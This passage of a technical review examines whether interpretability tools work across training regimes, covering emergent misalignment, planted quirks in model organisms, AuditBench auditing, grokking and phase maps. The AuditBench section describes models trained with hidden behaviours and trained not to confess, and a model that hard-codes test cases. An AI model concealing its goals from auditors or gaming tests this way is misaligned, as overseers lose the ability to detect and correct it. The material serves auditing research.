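That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the cosine came from a rank-1 adapter, whereas the misalignment scores came from a much larger adapter with a different learning rate. They also scored behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint. With a checkpoint every five steps, the scores would be 125 steps apart, too far to establish whether behaviour changed at step 200. Their results cast doubt on how reproducible the turn is but don't settle its timing.

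Their experiment also shows that a superficial difference in the data can make behaviour change suddenly. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to remove the misalignment, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

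None of these accounts reports the accuracy of an interpretability tool before and after the change. The nearest evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which applied an SAE trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to later versions of the model. Rao and colleagues describe its main result as a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicts emergent misalignment. An SAE trained before fine-tuning can therefore still contain a useful direction afterwards, but the result doesn't show whether the SAE's accuracy dipped during fine-tuning.

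Rank-1 adapters would make it easy to check whether a probe still works after the turn. A researcher could train a probe for harmful advice on the original model, keep it fixed, and test it on the same labelled texts at every checkpoint around the turn. Training a second probe afresh at each checkpoint would help show whether the information had been lost or had moved to a different direction. If only the fixed probe got worse, the information would still be in the activations, but in a direction that probe no longer detected.

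## Planted behaviours: how the training method changes what auditors find

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared tools' accuracy on models trained in different ways, which none of the fine-tuning experiments in the previous section did. They used 61 small language models, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still worked much better on some of these models than on others.

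### Seven ways to plant a quirk

A model with the cake quirk gives false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F. The Italian quirk makes a model favour Italian dishes when the conversation is about food, and the submarine quirk makes it bring up submarines when the topic is military. Szablewski and colleagues planted all three in OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, and in gemma-3-1b-it, a Google model of similar size. They used three kinds of training data:

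- *Demonstrations* are conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk.
- *Documents* are invented texts, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey the quirk indirectly.
- *Preference pairs* contain two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the one with the quirk. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The researchers used each kind of data in two ways, alone and mixed in equal parts with unrelated data, which makes six methods. All six add the quirk after the model's normal training has ended.

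The seventh method, *integrated* training, builds the quirk into the model's normal training. OLMo's training includes a DPO stage with 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added pairs so that up to 2.5 per cent of them favoured the quirk, then reran the whole stage. This is closer to how a model might pick up a quirk by accident.

### Why the quirks had to be equally strong

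If two training methods produced models that mentioned submarines in 80 and 30 per cent of their answers, a tool might do better on the first model only because there was more to find. To avoid this, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts, and tuned the learning rate and the amount of training until the rates were similar. After training, the OLMo models showed the cake quirk 23 to 31 per cent of the time, up from about 3 per cent; the Italian quirk 9 to 15 per cent of the time, up from about 3 per cent; and the submarine quirk 75 to 81 per cent of the time, up from about 21 per cent.

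They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared on unrelated prompts and that a language model could not easily guess them from ordinary outputs. The submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so they excluded these models from the main results.

The match is looser than it looks for the Italian quirk, whose rate rose by about 6 percentage points in the least affected OLMo model and by more than 11 in the most affected. A single rate is also a poor measure of how a quirk appears in a model's behaviour. In a July 2026 post, also called *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers say they suspect that the methods produce behavioural differences their measure doesn't capture.

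Matching the quirks also meant that other settings had to differ. For the Italian quirk in OLMo, the six later methods used between 224 and 3,904 training examples, and their learning rates differed by a factor of 20. Each "method" is therefore a combination of settings, and we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters.

### Four tools and their scores

All four tools use activation differences, which are the quirky model's activations minus those of an earlier checkpoint without the quirk. For three of the tools, the researchers averaged these differences over 10,000 ordinary conversations.

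| Tool | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | The oracle describes activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an investigator guesses the quirk from the descriptions | Share of guesses judged correct |
| Steering | The average difference is added to the model's activations, and an investigator compares its answers with and without this change | Closeness of the guess to the truth, from 1 to 5 |
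| Logit lens | The model's readout turns the average difference into probabilities for words | Total probability of words related to the quirk, among the top 100 |
| Jacobian lens | Like the logit lens, with a correction for changes in representation between layers | Same as for the logit lens |

The investigator is a language model that doesn't know the quirk, so the oracle and steering scores come close to measuring discovery. For the two lenses, a judge who already knows the quirk marks the relevant words, so a high score shows that the information is present, but not that an auditor would recognise it.

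Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on twelve Gemma models, but only one model scored above the noise level on general prompts. Prompts about military topics gave a clear signal for all five submarine models they tested, but an auditor would already have to know the topic to write such prompts.

### The easiest and hardest models

The logit lens scores on OLMo show how much the training method matters. Each entry is the highest score across the three layers tested.

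| Training method | Cake | Italian | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | Left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |

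Among the submarine models, the highest score is 20 times the lowest. The integrated model has the lowest score but mentions submarines most often (80.5 per cent of the time, against 75.2 per cent for the highest-scoring model), so the strength of the quirk doesn't explain the difference. Many of the small values in the other two columns are within the noise, so their ratios mean little.

No training method gives the highest scores for every quirk. Training on documents gives the highest scores for the cake quirk but some of the lowest for the Italian one. The ranking can also depend on the layer. The submarine model trained on unmixed demonstrations has the lowest score of the five in OLMo's second-to-last layer, at 0.3 per cent, but the highest in the last layer, at 68.7 per cent. Rankings also differ between tools, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma.

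Integrated training comes closest to being an exception. It gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and steering for essentially every quirk and both base models. The oracle's average accuracy was 10.8 per cent on integrated models, compared with 41.1 per cent across all trained models. With the logit lens, the integrated model has the highest score for the Italian quirk, but this is weak evidence against the pattern because the score comes from the middle layer, where all scores for that quirk are at or below the noise level, according to the paper's appendix. In the later layers, the integrated model scores only 0.27 per cent.

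All these scores depend on comparing the model with a clean earlier checkpoint. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the easiest submarine model without this comparison, the score fell from 68.7 per cent to less than 0.03 per cent in every layer. Oracles without a comparison did about equally well on all the Italian models, but their accuracy varied widely when they had one. So one thing the training method changes is how clearly the quirk stands out from the earlier checkpoint.

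### Mixing in unrelated data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts or giving bad medical advice. They measured how each model's activations differed from those of the original model on the first few tokens of random, unrelated web text. The average difference still revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. An investigator with these readings and five questions identified the broad purpose of 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an investigator with 50 questions and no readings.

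Minder and colleagues suspected that this was a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two, as expected if the models had overfitted. In the third, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but other replacements had similar effects in that model.

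If so, unrelated data should weaken the trace, because training would then penalise constantly representing "cake". Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. One ordinary text for every ten documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. The traces fell to the baseline immediately in Llama 3.2 1B but declined more gradually in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

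However, as the share of ordinary text rose, the models, especially Llama, also believed the false facts less firmly, so the weaker traces may partly reflect weaker learning. Weaker learning probably isn't the whole explanation, since beliefs weakened much less in the other two models. In a separate test, models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations stayed misaligned, though their traces were weaker.

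Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect of mixing when the quirks were matched in strength. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. The logit lens tended to score lower on mixed models, and steering produced too few usable comparisons to judge.

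Some of these pairs of models differ in much more than mixing. For the Italian quirk, the model trained on mixed preference pairs used 256 examples in batches of 16, while the unmixed one used 2,560 in batches of 128. The mixed model's learning rate was also ten times as high, so its higher logit-lens score may have nothing to do with the unrelated data. The submarine models trained on preference pairs make a cleaner comparison, since they had the same learning rate and batch size and were trained on 320 and 368 quirk examples. For these models, mixing cut the logit-lens score from 20.8 to 9.5 per cent.

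### Distillation, data sources and random seeds

Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models by *distillation*, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. Some teachers were the quirky models, and others were ordinary models with the quirk written into their prompts. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits even from answers unrelated to those traits. The researchers again matched the strength of the quirks.

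| Models | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given preference pairs after normal training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated models | 4.8% |

The last two figures are close to the noise level, which reached 6.4 per cent in one check. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a recognisable trace in the teacher. The student learns from answers in the teacher's normal style, so it acquires the quirk without that trace.

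This is plausible but untested, and distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Quirks were comparatively easy to read in students of prompted teachers, although those teachers often showed the quirk where it didn't belong, which may have helped the oracle.

The source of the training data also mattered. In the original submarine data, a language model had rewritten answers from existing conversations to include submarines. Szablewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on entirely synthetic conversations. These models were generally harder to read with steering and the logit lens, by amounts that varied between training methods. The quirk rates of corresponding models differed by up to 9 percentage points, so this comparison was less closely matched.

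The researchers trained every OLMo model with the cake quirk in three different data orders, and the scores within each set of three were usually close. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between training methods for that quirk. But most tools already scored poorly on the cake quirk, so their scores had little room to fall. A quirk with intermediate scores would have been a better test.

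### Fourteen behaviours in a larger model

*AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models, extends the comparison to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and to more worrying behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations or documents to plant 14 such behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They then trained each model not to confess, either by giving it evasive answers to copy or by using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalised confessions.

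An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most tests, use one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and then been trained to copy evasive answers, but in 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and then undergone KTO.

The training method even determined whether tools that use the model's internals helped at all:

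| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Copying evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Copying evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate because the investigator spends its limited effort on false leads. A tool can also find the right evidence that the investigator then fails to use. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hard-coding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. The success rates therefore measure the tool and investigator together. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't match the strength of the behaviours across training methods, so some of the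 variation may come from behaviours that were easier to see.

Models trained on documents may also be easy to audit because they can repeat their training data. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen. None of the prompts were about the fictional AI system in the training documents, but 15.2 per cent of 18,584 completions mentioned that system or its maker. In a sample of these, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as established fact. That would be about 3 per cent of all completions, enough for a patient reader to find the behaviour without access to the model's internals. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the main results came from the Llama models, for which Arcadia Alignment did not report a rate of such leaks.

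### A sweep over the mixing ratio

These studies provide good evidence that a tool's accuracy depends on how a model was trained, but they can't show a phase transition. Demonstrations, documents and preference pairs are separate methods, with no settings between them where a jump could occur. The mixing ratio can vary continuously, but Szablewski and colleagues tested only two values. Minder and colleagues tested more, but the sharpest drop, in Llama, came between no mixing and their first mixed setting, and the model's belief in the false facts weakened at the same time.

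A finer sweep would take fairly little compute. A researcher could take the submarine quirk in OLMo, where the tools have a clear signal, and train on preference pairs with between 0 and 2 unrelated examples per quirk example. Most of the ratios should be below 0.1, for example 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07. Ten ratios with ten random seeds each would require 100 training runs. Szablewski and colleagues report about half an hour per run on one A100 processor, so training would take roughly 50 processor-hours, plus the time needed to run the tools.

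The learning rate and batch size should stay fixed. To match the strength of the quirk, the researcher could save many checkpoints in each run and compare checkpoints across runs that have the same quirk rate. The number of updates would still vary, but the researcher could use the other checkpoints to estimate how much the scores depend on that number.

The sweep also needs a measure of the network that doesn't depend on the investigator's guess, such as the length of the average activation difference relative to that of the activations. This relative length might shrink smoothly while the investigator goes from nearly always right to nearly always wrong over a narrow range of ratios, because a correct guess requires a minimum amount of evidence. The tool's accuracy would then change abruptly without an abrupt change in the network.

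If the length itself appeared to jump, the researcher would look at the values from individual seeds near the jump. Two separate groups of values would suggest two kinds of solution, while a single group that shifts gradually would suggest a crossover. Repeating the sweep on larger models would show whether the change becomes sharper with size.

The most informative experiment would train two models on the same mixture, at a ratio near the apparent jump, until their scores stopped changing. One model would start clean, and the other would already have been trained on unmixed quirk data. If the scores settled at different values with equally strong quirks, the network would have two stable states at one setting, like the three-layer chain. If the scores settled at the same value, a discontinuous transition would be unlikely, though a continuous one would still be possible.

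## How abrupt the changes are across the cases

The seven cases differ in how abruptly the network changes and in how well anyone has tested this. The table leaves out the linear chains, which have exact solutions and serve as a worked example below.

| Case | Control parameter | Order parameter | Tool | Tool's accuracy measured across the change? | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed generalisation | Training step, amount of data, weight decay | Accuracy on unseen examples | SAE trained with labels | Yes, during training | Sudden in single runs |
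| Clock and Pizza | Attention rate, width | Gradient symmetry, distance irrelevance | Formula fitted to the outputs | No | Probably gradual |
| Teacher and student | Examples per weight | Neuron overlap | Reading single neurons | No, only inferred from the overlap | A jump in theory if all neurons matter equally |
| Superposition | Sparsity, width | Dimensionality, share of features represented | SAE | No | A jump with two features, continuous in one theory of large networks |
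| SAE settings | Penalty, dictionary size, number of features | Share of true features recovered | The SAE itself | Yes, but no clear boundary | Steep decline over four sizes |
| Language model training | Training step | Change in readout or feature directions | Probes retrained at each checkpoint | Partly | Fast, but checkpoints are far apart |
| Planted quirks | Training method, mixing ratio | None established | Oracles, steering, lenses | Yes, between methods | Unknown |

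A steep curve is weak evidence of a transition, because smooth changes can look steep too. Four checks are more informative:

- **Metric:** a continuous score should show the same break as a pass-or-fail score.
- **Seeds:** near a discontinuous transition, runs with identical settings often fall into two groups.
- **Size:** the change should sharpen as the system grows.
- **Direction:** at a discontinuous transition, raising the control parameter and then lowering it can give two different boundaries.

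### Smooth progress and steep scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a significant jump in arithmetic between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Researchers came to use the word *emergent* for abilities that large models have and small ones lack. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that these jumps come from the choice of metric rather than a fundamental change in the models.

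Suppose that an answer counts as correct only if every step is right, that errors at different steps are independent, and that each model in a series makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Model | Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 40 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 34.9% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 59.9% | 12.9% |
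| 5 | 97.5% | 77.6% | 36.3% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 88.2% | 60.5% |

A researcher who tested only models 3 and 6 on the 40-step task would see accuracy jump from 1.5 to 60.5 per cent, although nothing special happens between them.

A pass mark can make a benchmark result jump even when the underlying score rises steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score z = a log s + b, where s is the model's scale. If a benchmark counts only whether z exceeds a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 when z crosses it. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer also made emergence appear in a vision model by applying the harsh metrics common in language research.

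Recovery tests for SAEs have the same weakness. If a change of settings raised every dictionary entry's cosine similarity from 0.94 to 0.96, measured recovery would jump from 0 to 100 per cent with a cutoff of 0.95. Plotting the cosine similarities would show that the change was small.

Metric choice doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. On four benchmarks of exam questions and word problems, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually rather than jumping. For two of the benchmarks they also used continuous scores, including the probability of the correct choice, and found the same turning point.

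The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities under other metrics. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. For four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the statistic divides the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10. The result, 8.5, is below their cutoff for emergence, despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

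### Runs that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues used hundreds of random seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The two groups remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

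The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. Someone who trains only one network per size sees a jump when the next network happens to succeed, and the jump may appear at a different size with another seed. Each network can therefore clearly succeed or fail even though there is no sharp boundary in size between the two outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. They made 80 copies, each with its last attention layer and readout randomised differently, and continued training them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the models failed to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, and the split also appeared in the loss. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around chance or better. The models started from the same pretrained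 weights in all other layers, so they are less independent than 80 full training runs.

In the addition task, the split appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so the experiment can't distinguish a jump from a fast change. In the proposed sweep over mixing ratios, finding two groups of seeds at one ratio would therefore not be enough to show that the typical outcome changes abruptly.

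### Sharpening with size

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the size test to modular addition. They kept the transformer fixed and treated the modulus p as the size of the system. Their control parameter was f, the fraction of the addition table used for training. From the activations on held-out pairs, they computed the order parameter

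m = log(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all other directions),

which grows as the representation condenses into a few directions.

With 13 moduli from 53 to 251 and 50 seeds per setting, the rise of m with f became steeper as p grew. A second experiment covered six moduli up to 397 and values of f close to the boundary. Bi and colleagues borrowed two standard tests from physics. The first uses the ratio

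U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets are averages over seeds. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at nearly the same point, and here they crossed near f = 0.42.

The other test uses the variance of m between seeds, which peaks near the boundary. The peak keeps growing with size at a true transition but levels off at a crossover. Continued growth fitted the data better than levelling off by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing fits. This difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4,400.

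This is the best evidence that grokking is more than a crossover, but it has limits. Bi and colleagues compared continued growth with only one formula for levelling off, and their largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest. Runs also lasted at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples, so at f = 0.40 a network with p = 149 could train on each pair in its training set about 2,300 times, but one with p = 397 only about 325 times. Some of the variation between seeds at large p may therefore come from runs that were too short for the network to generalise.

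Whether the transition is continuous remains open. At the two largest moduli, U became negative near the boundary, which suggests a discontinuous transition, but the 50 values of m still formed a single group.

### Sweeping in both directions

The three-layer chain is an example of what the direction test detects. Suppose weight decay w rises slowly and each network starts from the previous one's weights. The learned solution persists beyond w = 0.397, where the two minima are equally deep, and disappears only at about 0.472. The slope then drops from 0.25 to 0. If w then falls, the network stays at zero. A two-layer chain would follow the same curve in both directions, given a tiny push away from zero.

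Ersoy and Wiesner ran part of this test on small non-linear networks with two hidden layers. Networks that started from the previous solution kept it at weight decays where networks that started from fresh random weights failed to learn the task. Near the boundary, only some of the fresh networks learned it. These results are good evidence for two stable states, but Ersoy and Wiesner did not sweep weight decay back down.

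*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) also swept only upwards, in a network that classifies handwritten digits. It found five main transitions, at which the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that began at different minima gave indistinguishable curves.

### What "first-order" refers to

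Papers use different quantities to determine the order of a transition. Ziyin and Ueda use derivatives of the lowest attainable loss. For the chains, the first derivative with respect to w is u² with two layers and 1.5u² with three. With three layers, it drops from 0.94 to 0 at the threshold, so the transition is first-order. With two layers, it falls continuously to zero as 1 − w, but its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at w = 1, so the transition is second-order.

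Ersoy and Wiesner plot the error, without the penalty, against weight decay, and call a jump first-order and a smooth curve second-order. Differentiating the loss instead would give the same labels in the chains, because the error jumps exactly when the weights do.

The later paper, by Ersoy and colleagues, is less consistent. It describes transitions as jumps in the error in one place and as "discontinuous slopes in the error function" in another. In the two-layer chain, the error is w²/2 up to w = 1 and 1/2 above that, so its slope changes suddenly from 1 to 0. Taken literally, the second description therefore fits a second-order transition.

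A jump in the measured total loss suggests that the network had stayed in a worse solution, because the lowest attainable loss can't jump. In the upward sweep of the three-layer chain, for example, the loss drops from 0.5625 to 0.5 when the learned solution disappears.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) developed a theory for two networks with one hidden layer. One learns a cubic function of a single direction in the input, and the other learns modular addition. Training adds random noise and continues until the network reaches equilibrium, where its weights are effectively a sample from a Bayesian posterior.

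The order parameter Φ measures how far a neuron's weights point along the relevant feature. The probability of a given Φ is proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), where d is the size of the input and S doesn't grow with d. When d is large, nearly all neurons have values of Φ near the lowest points of S. With little data or strong noise, the only such point is Φ = 0. At a threshold, other minima far from zero become as low as the one at zero, and some neurons move there while the rest stay near zero. With still more data or less noise, nearly all neurons are near the new minima.

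Rubin and colleagues compare the intermediate state to vapour condensing into droplets. Each neuron that learns the feature reduces the remaining error, which reduces the benefit of other neurons learning it too. The minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of settings, and the share of neurons that have learned the feature grows across that range. For modular addition, the theory predicts this mixed state between noise variances of about 0.227 and 0.175, with the error falling by 30 per cent over that range. In simulations of the cubic task, with 200 networks at each scale, the transition became sharper as the system grew.

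If the theory is right, a tool that reads single neurons could improve gradually across a first-order transition, because each neuron changes abruptly but the tool's average score follows the share of neurons that have changed. The theory could also explain why Bi and colleagues saw only one group of seeds. Large networks at the same setting would have similar shares of changed neurons, so the two groups would appear among the neurons of one network rather than among the seeds.

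The theory covers less than the paper's title suggests. Its control parameters are noise, data and width, not training time. Its main approximation averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. An appendix shows, however, that the change in features also occurs with finite datasets. The modular addition model needs an unusual extra penalty on the weights. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but their main experiments sample networks at equilibrium, where the starting point shouldn't matter.

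### Transitions in the posterior and in training time

A *Bayesian* transition is a change in which solutions the data favour, while a *dynamical* transition is a sudden change as one network trains. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied both in a network that stores six features in two dimensions. For n examples, the posterior favours the type of solution with the lowest value of

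nL + λ log n + c,

where L is its loss, c is roughly constant and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has L = 0.069 and λ = 7. A hexagon, which stores all six, has L = 0.048 and λ = 8.5. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples makes the hexagon's advantage in loss ten times as large but its complexity penalty only 1.5 times as large, so with enough data the hexagon wins. Samples from the posterior confirmed the main transition that the theory predicted.

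During ordinary training of the same model, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. Based on evidence from this toy model, Chen and colleagues propose that every such dynamical transition has a Bayesian transition behind it.

A sudden improvement during training doesn't require any change in the best solution. In a two-layer chain without weight decay, the best slope is always 1. If both weights start small and equal, gradient descent with very small steps makes the slope s follow

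ds/dt = 2s(1 − s),

which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from s = 0.0001, the slope takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. Starting from s = 0.00000001, the wait grows to 8.1 units but the rise still takes 2.2. The delay comes from the two weights depending on each other, because neither can improve the output much while the other is small.

This matters for *developmental interpretability*, which tries to understand networks through the transitions in their training. Critics accept that toy models have true transitions but know of no confirmed case in a realistic network. They suspect that the S-shaped loss curves seen when induction heads form come from parts that depend on each other, as in the chain. Proponents reply that the two kinds of transition are distinct but linked. They concede that nobody has established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks,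 but they expect them to exist and propose looking for them by estimating λ before and after a change. They argue that, with enough data, a Bayesian transition mainly requires the later solution to have the higher λ.

By that criterion, grokking may be a purely dynamical change in some networks. Bereska and colleagues saw the estimated λ fall as their network learned modular addition. If the network already fitted its training pairs, the formula suggests that the posterior favoured the generalising solution before the jump, and that training took a long time to reach it.

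### Where the cases agree and where they part

In each of the solvable models, individual parts of a network can change abruptly while the network as a whole changes gradually. In the linear networks, features disappear one at a time as weight decay rises. Teacher neurons with different readout weights take different amounts of data to learn. In large superposition models, each feature's vector is either long or close to zero, while the share of represented features grows smoothly. An average over features or neurons can therefore hide the jumps that matter to an auditor looking for one particular feature.

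The cases differ in what causes the change. In the teacher-student and superposition models, changing the control parameter changes which solution is best. In language models, researchers have mostly followed a single network during training, so the best solution may have stayed the same throughout. The Clock and Pizza algorithms may not be separate solutions.

The strongest evidence for jumps comes from the linear chains, the teacher-student networks and the small superposition models, but nobody has measured an interpretability tool's accuracy on both sides of a jump in these cases. Nor has anyone shown that a jump in the network causes the largest measured differences in accuracy, which come from SAEs on synthetic data and from planted quirks.

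## How an auditor could tell which regime a model is in

Even if researchers established that a tool works in one training regime and fails in another, an auditor would still have to find out which regime the model is in. The auditor's access determines what they can measure. Some auditors have only the final weights, while others also have the training data, saved checkpoints or the means to train new networks.

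### A map of load and temperature

In 2021, Yaoqing Yang and colleagues proposed a map that sorts ordinary networks into regimes by two properties of their training. *Load* is the amount of training data relative to the size of the network. *Temperature* is the amount of noise in the training updates, which rises with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, define temperature as the learning rate divided by the batch size. Their phase diagram plots temperature against the variance of the initial weights. Their small network failed to learn when either was too large, so load and temperature don't capture every setting that matters.

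Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, use four measurements to place a network on Yang's map:

- *Training loss* shows how well the network fits its training data.
- *Curvature* is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
- *Mode connectivity* compares two networks that differ only in their random seed. The researcher fits a curved path between their weights and subtracts the loss on the path from the average loss of the two networks, at the point where the difference is largest. (The paper's formula selects the smallest difference, which would always be zero and must be a slip.) If the networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss on the path reaches 1.2, the result is −1.0, so a barrier separates them.
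- *Similarity between seeds* measures how closely the outputs of two such networks agree on the same inputs, using a standard index called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

These measurements define five phases:

| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Mode connectivity | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: underfitted and undersized | High | High | Negative | Not used |
| II: underfitted | High | High | Positive | Not used |
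| III: undersized | Low | Low | Negative | Not used |
| IV-A: generalising | Low | Low | Near zero | High |
| IV-B: overfitted | Low | Low | Near zero | Low |

The last two labels are uncertain. Schürholt and colleagues call phase IV-B overfitted when they define it, but associate it with the best test accuracy when they discuss their results.

The map is also hard to use on a single model. "High" and "low" are relative to other networks on the same map, so the auditor needs those networks for comparison. Measuring mode connectivity or similarity requires a second network trained with a different seed. With one model and its training data, an auditor could at best separate phases I and II from the rest.

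### What changes from phase to phase

Schürholt and colleagues trained about 2,500 networks with between 11,000 and 900 million parameters and saved more than 60,000 checkpoints. The networks form 12 collections, called *model zoos*. Ten contain image classifiers, one contains 264 GPT-2 language models, and one contains 420 networks that solve an equation from physics. In most zoos, they varied the load by changing the network's width and the temperature by changing the batch size or learning rate, with three random seeds for each combination.

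All the phases appeared in every zoo, but their layout depended on the architecture, the data and the learning-rate schedule. Only the transformers had a sharp boundary at high temperature and low load. Some measurements also did not work the same way in every zoo. The best physics networks had high curvature, whereas the best networks usually have low curvature, and mode connectivity was noisy for GPT-2.

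The researchers then tested several ways of reusing trained networks and found that the results depended on the phase:

- **Transfer:** When they fine-tuned image classifiers on a similar set of images, networks from phase IV adapted best. With a less similar set, the best region of the map shifted.
- **Pruning:** Phase IV networks often stayed accurate after losing many of their weights, while some underfitted or poorly connected networks degraded quickly.
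- **Averaging checkpoints from one run:** This helped most in phases I and II, where it cancels out noise, and often added little in phase IV.
- **Averaging networks from different seeds:** This worked poorly in phases I and III, where a barrier separates the networks.

None of these methods is an interpretability tool, so the study does not show whether the accuracy of a probe or a sparse autoencoder depends on the phase. Pruning comes closest, because causal tests such as ablation also delete parts of a network. If networks in some phases are fragile, deleting almost any part might damage their behaviour, which would make an ablation look more informative than it is. The GPT-2 zoo would be convenient for checking this, since it already covers a grid of settings with three seeds each.

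The map also may not separate the regimes that matter for interpretability, because all four measurements concern the loss or the outputs. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both add perfectly, so they could fall in the same phase despite their different internals.

### With the final weights alone

An auditor who has only the weights can still look for patterns in each layer's weight matrix. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, used one such measure, the *spectral exponent*. For a matrix W with N rows, they calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. As training builds up correlations among the weights, some eigenvalues become much larger than the rest, and the density of eigenvalues of size s in this tail is roughly proportional to

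s^(−α).

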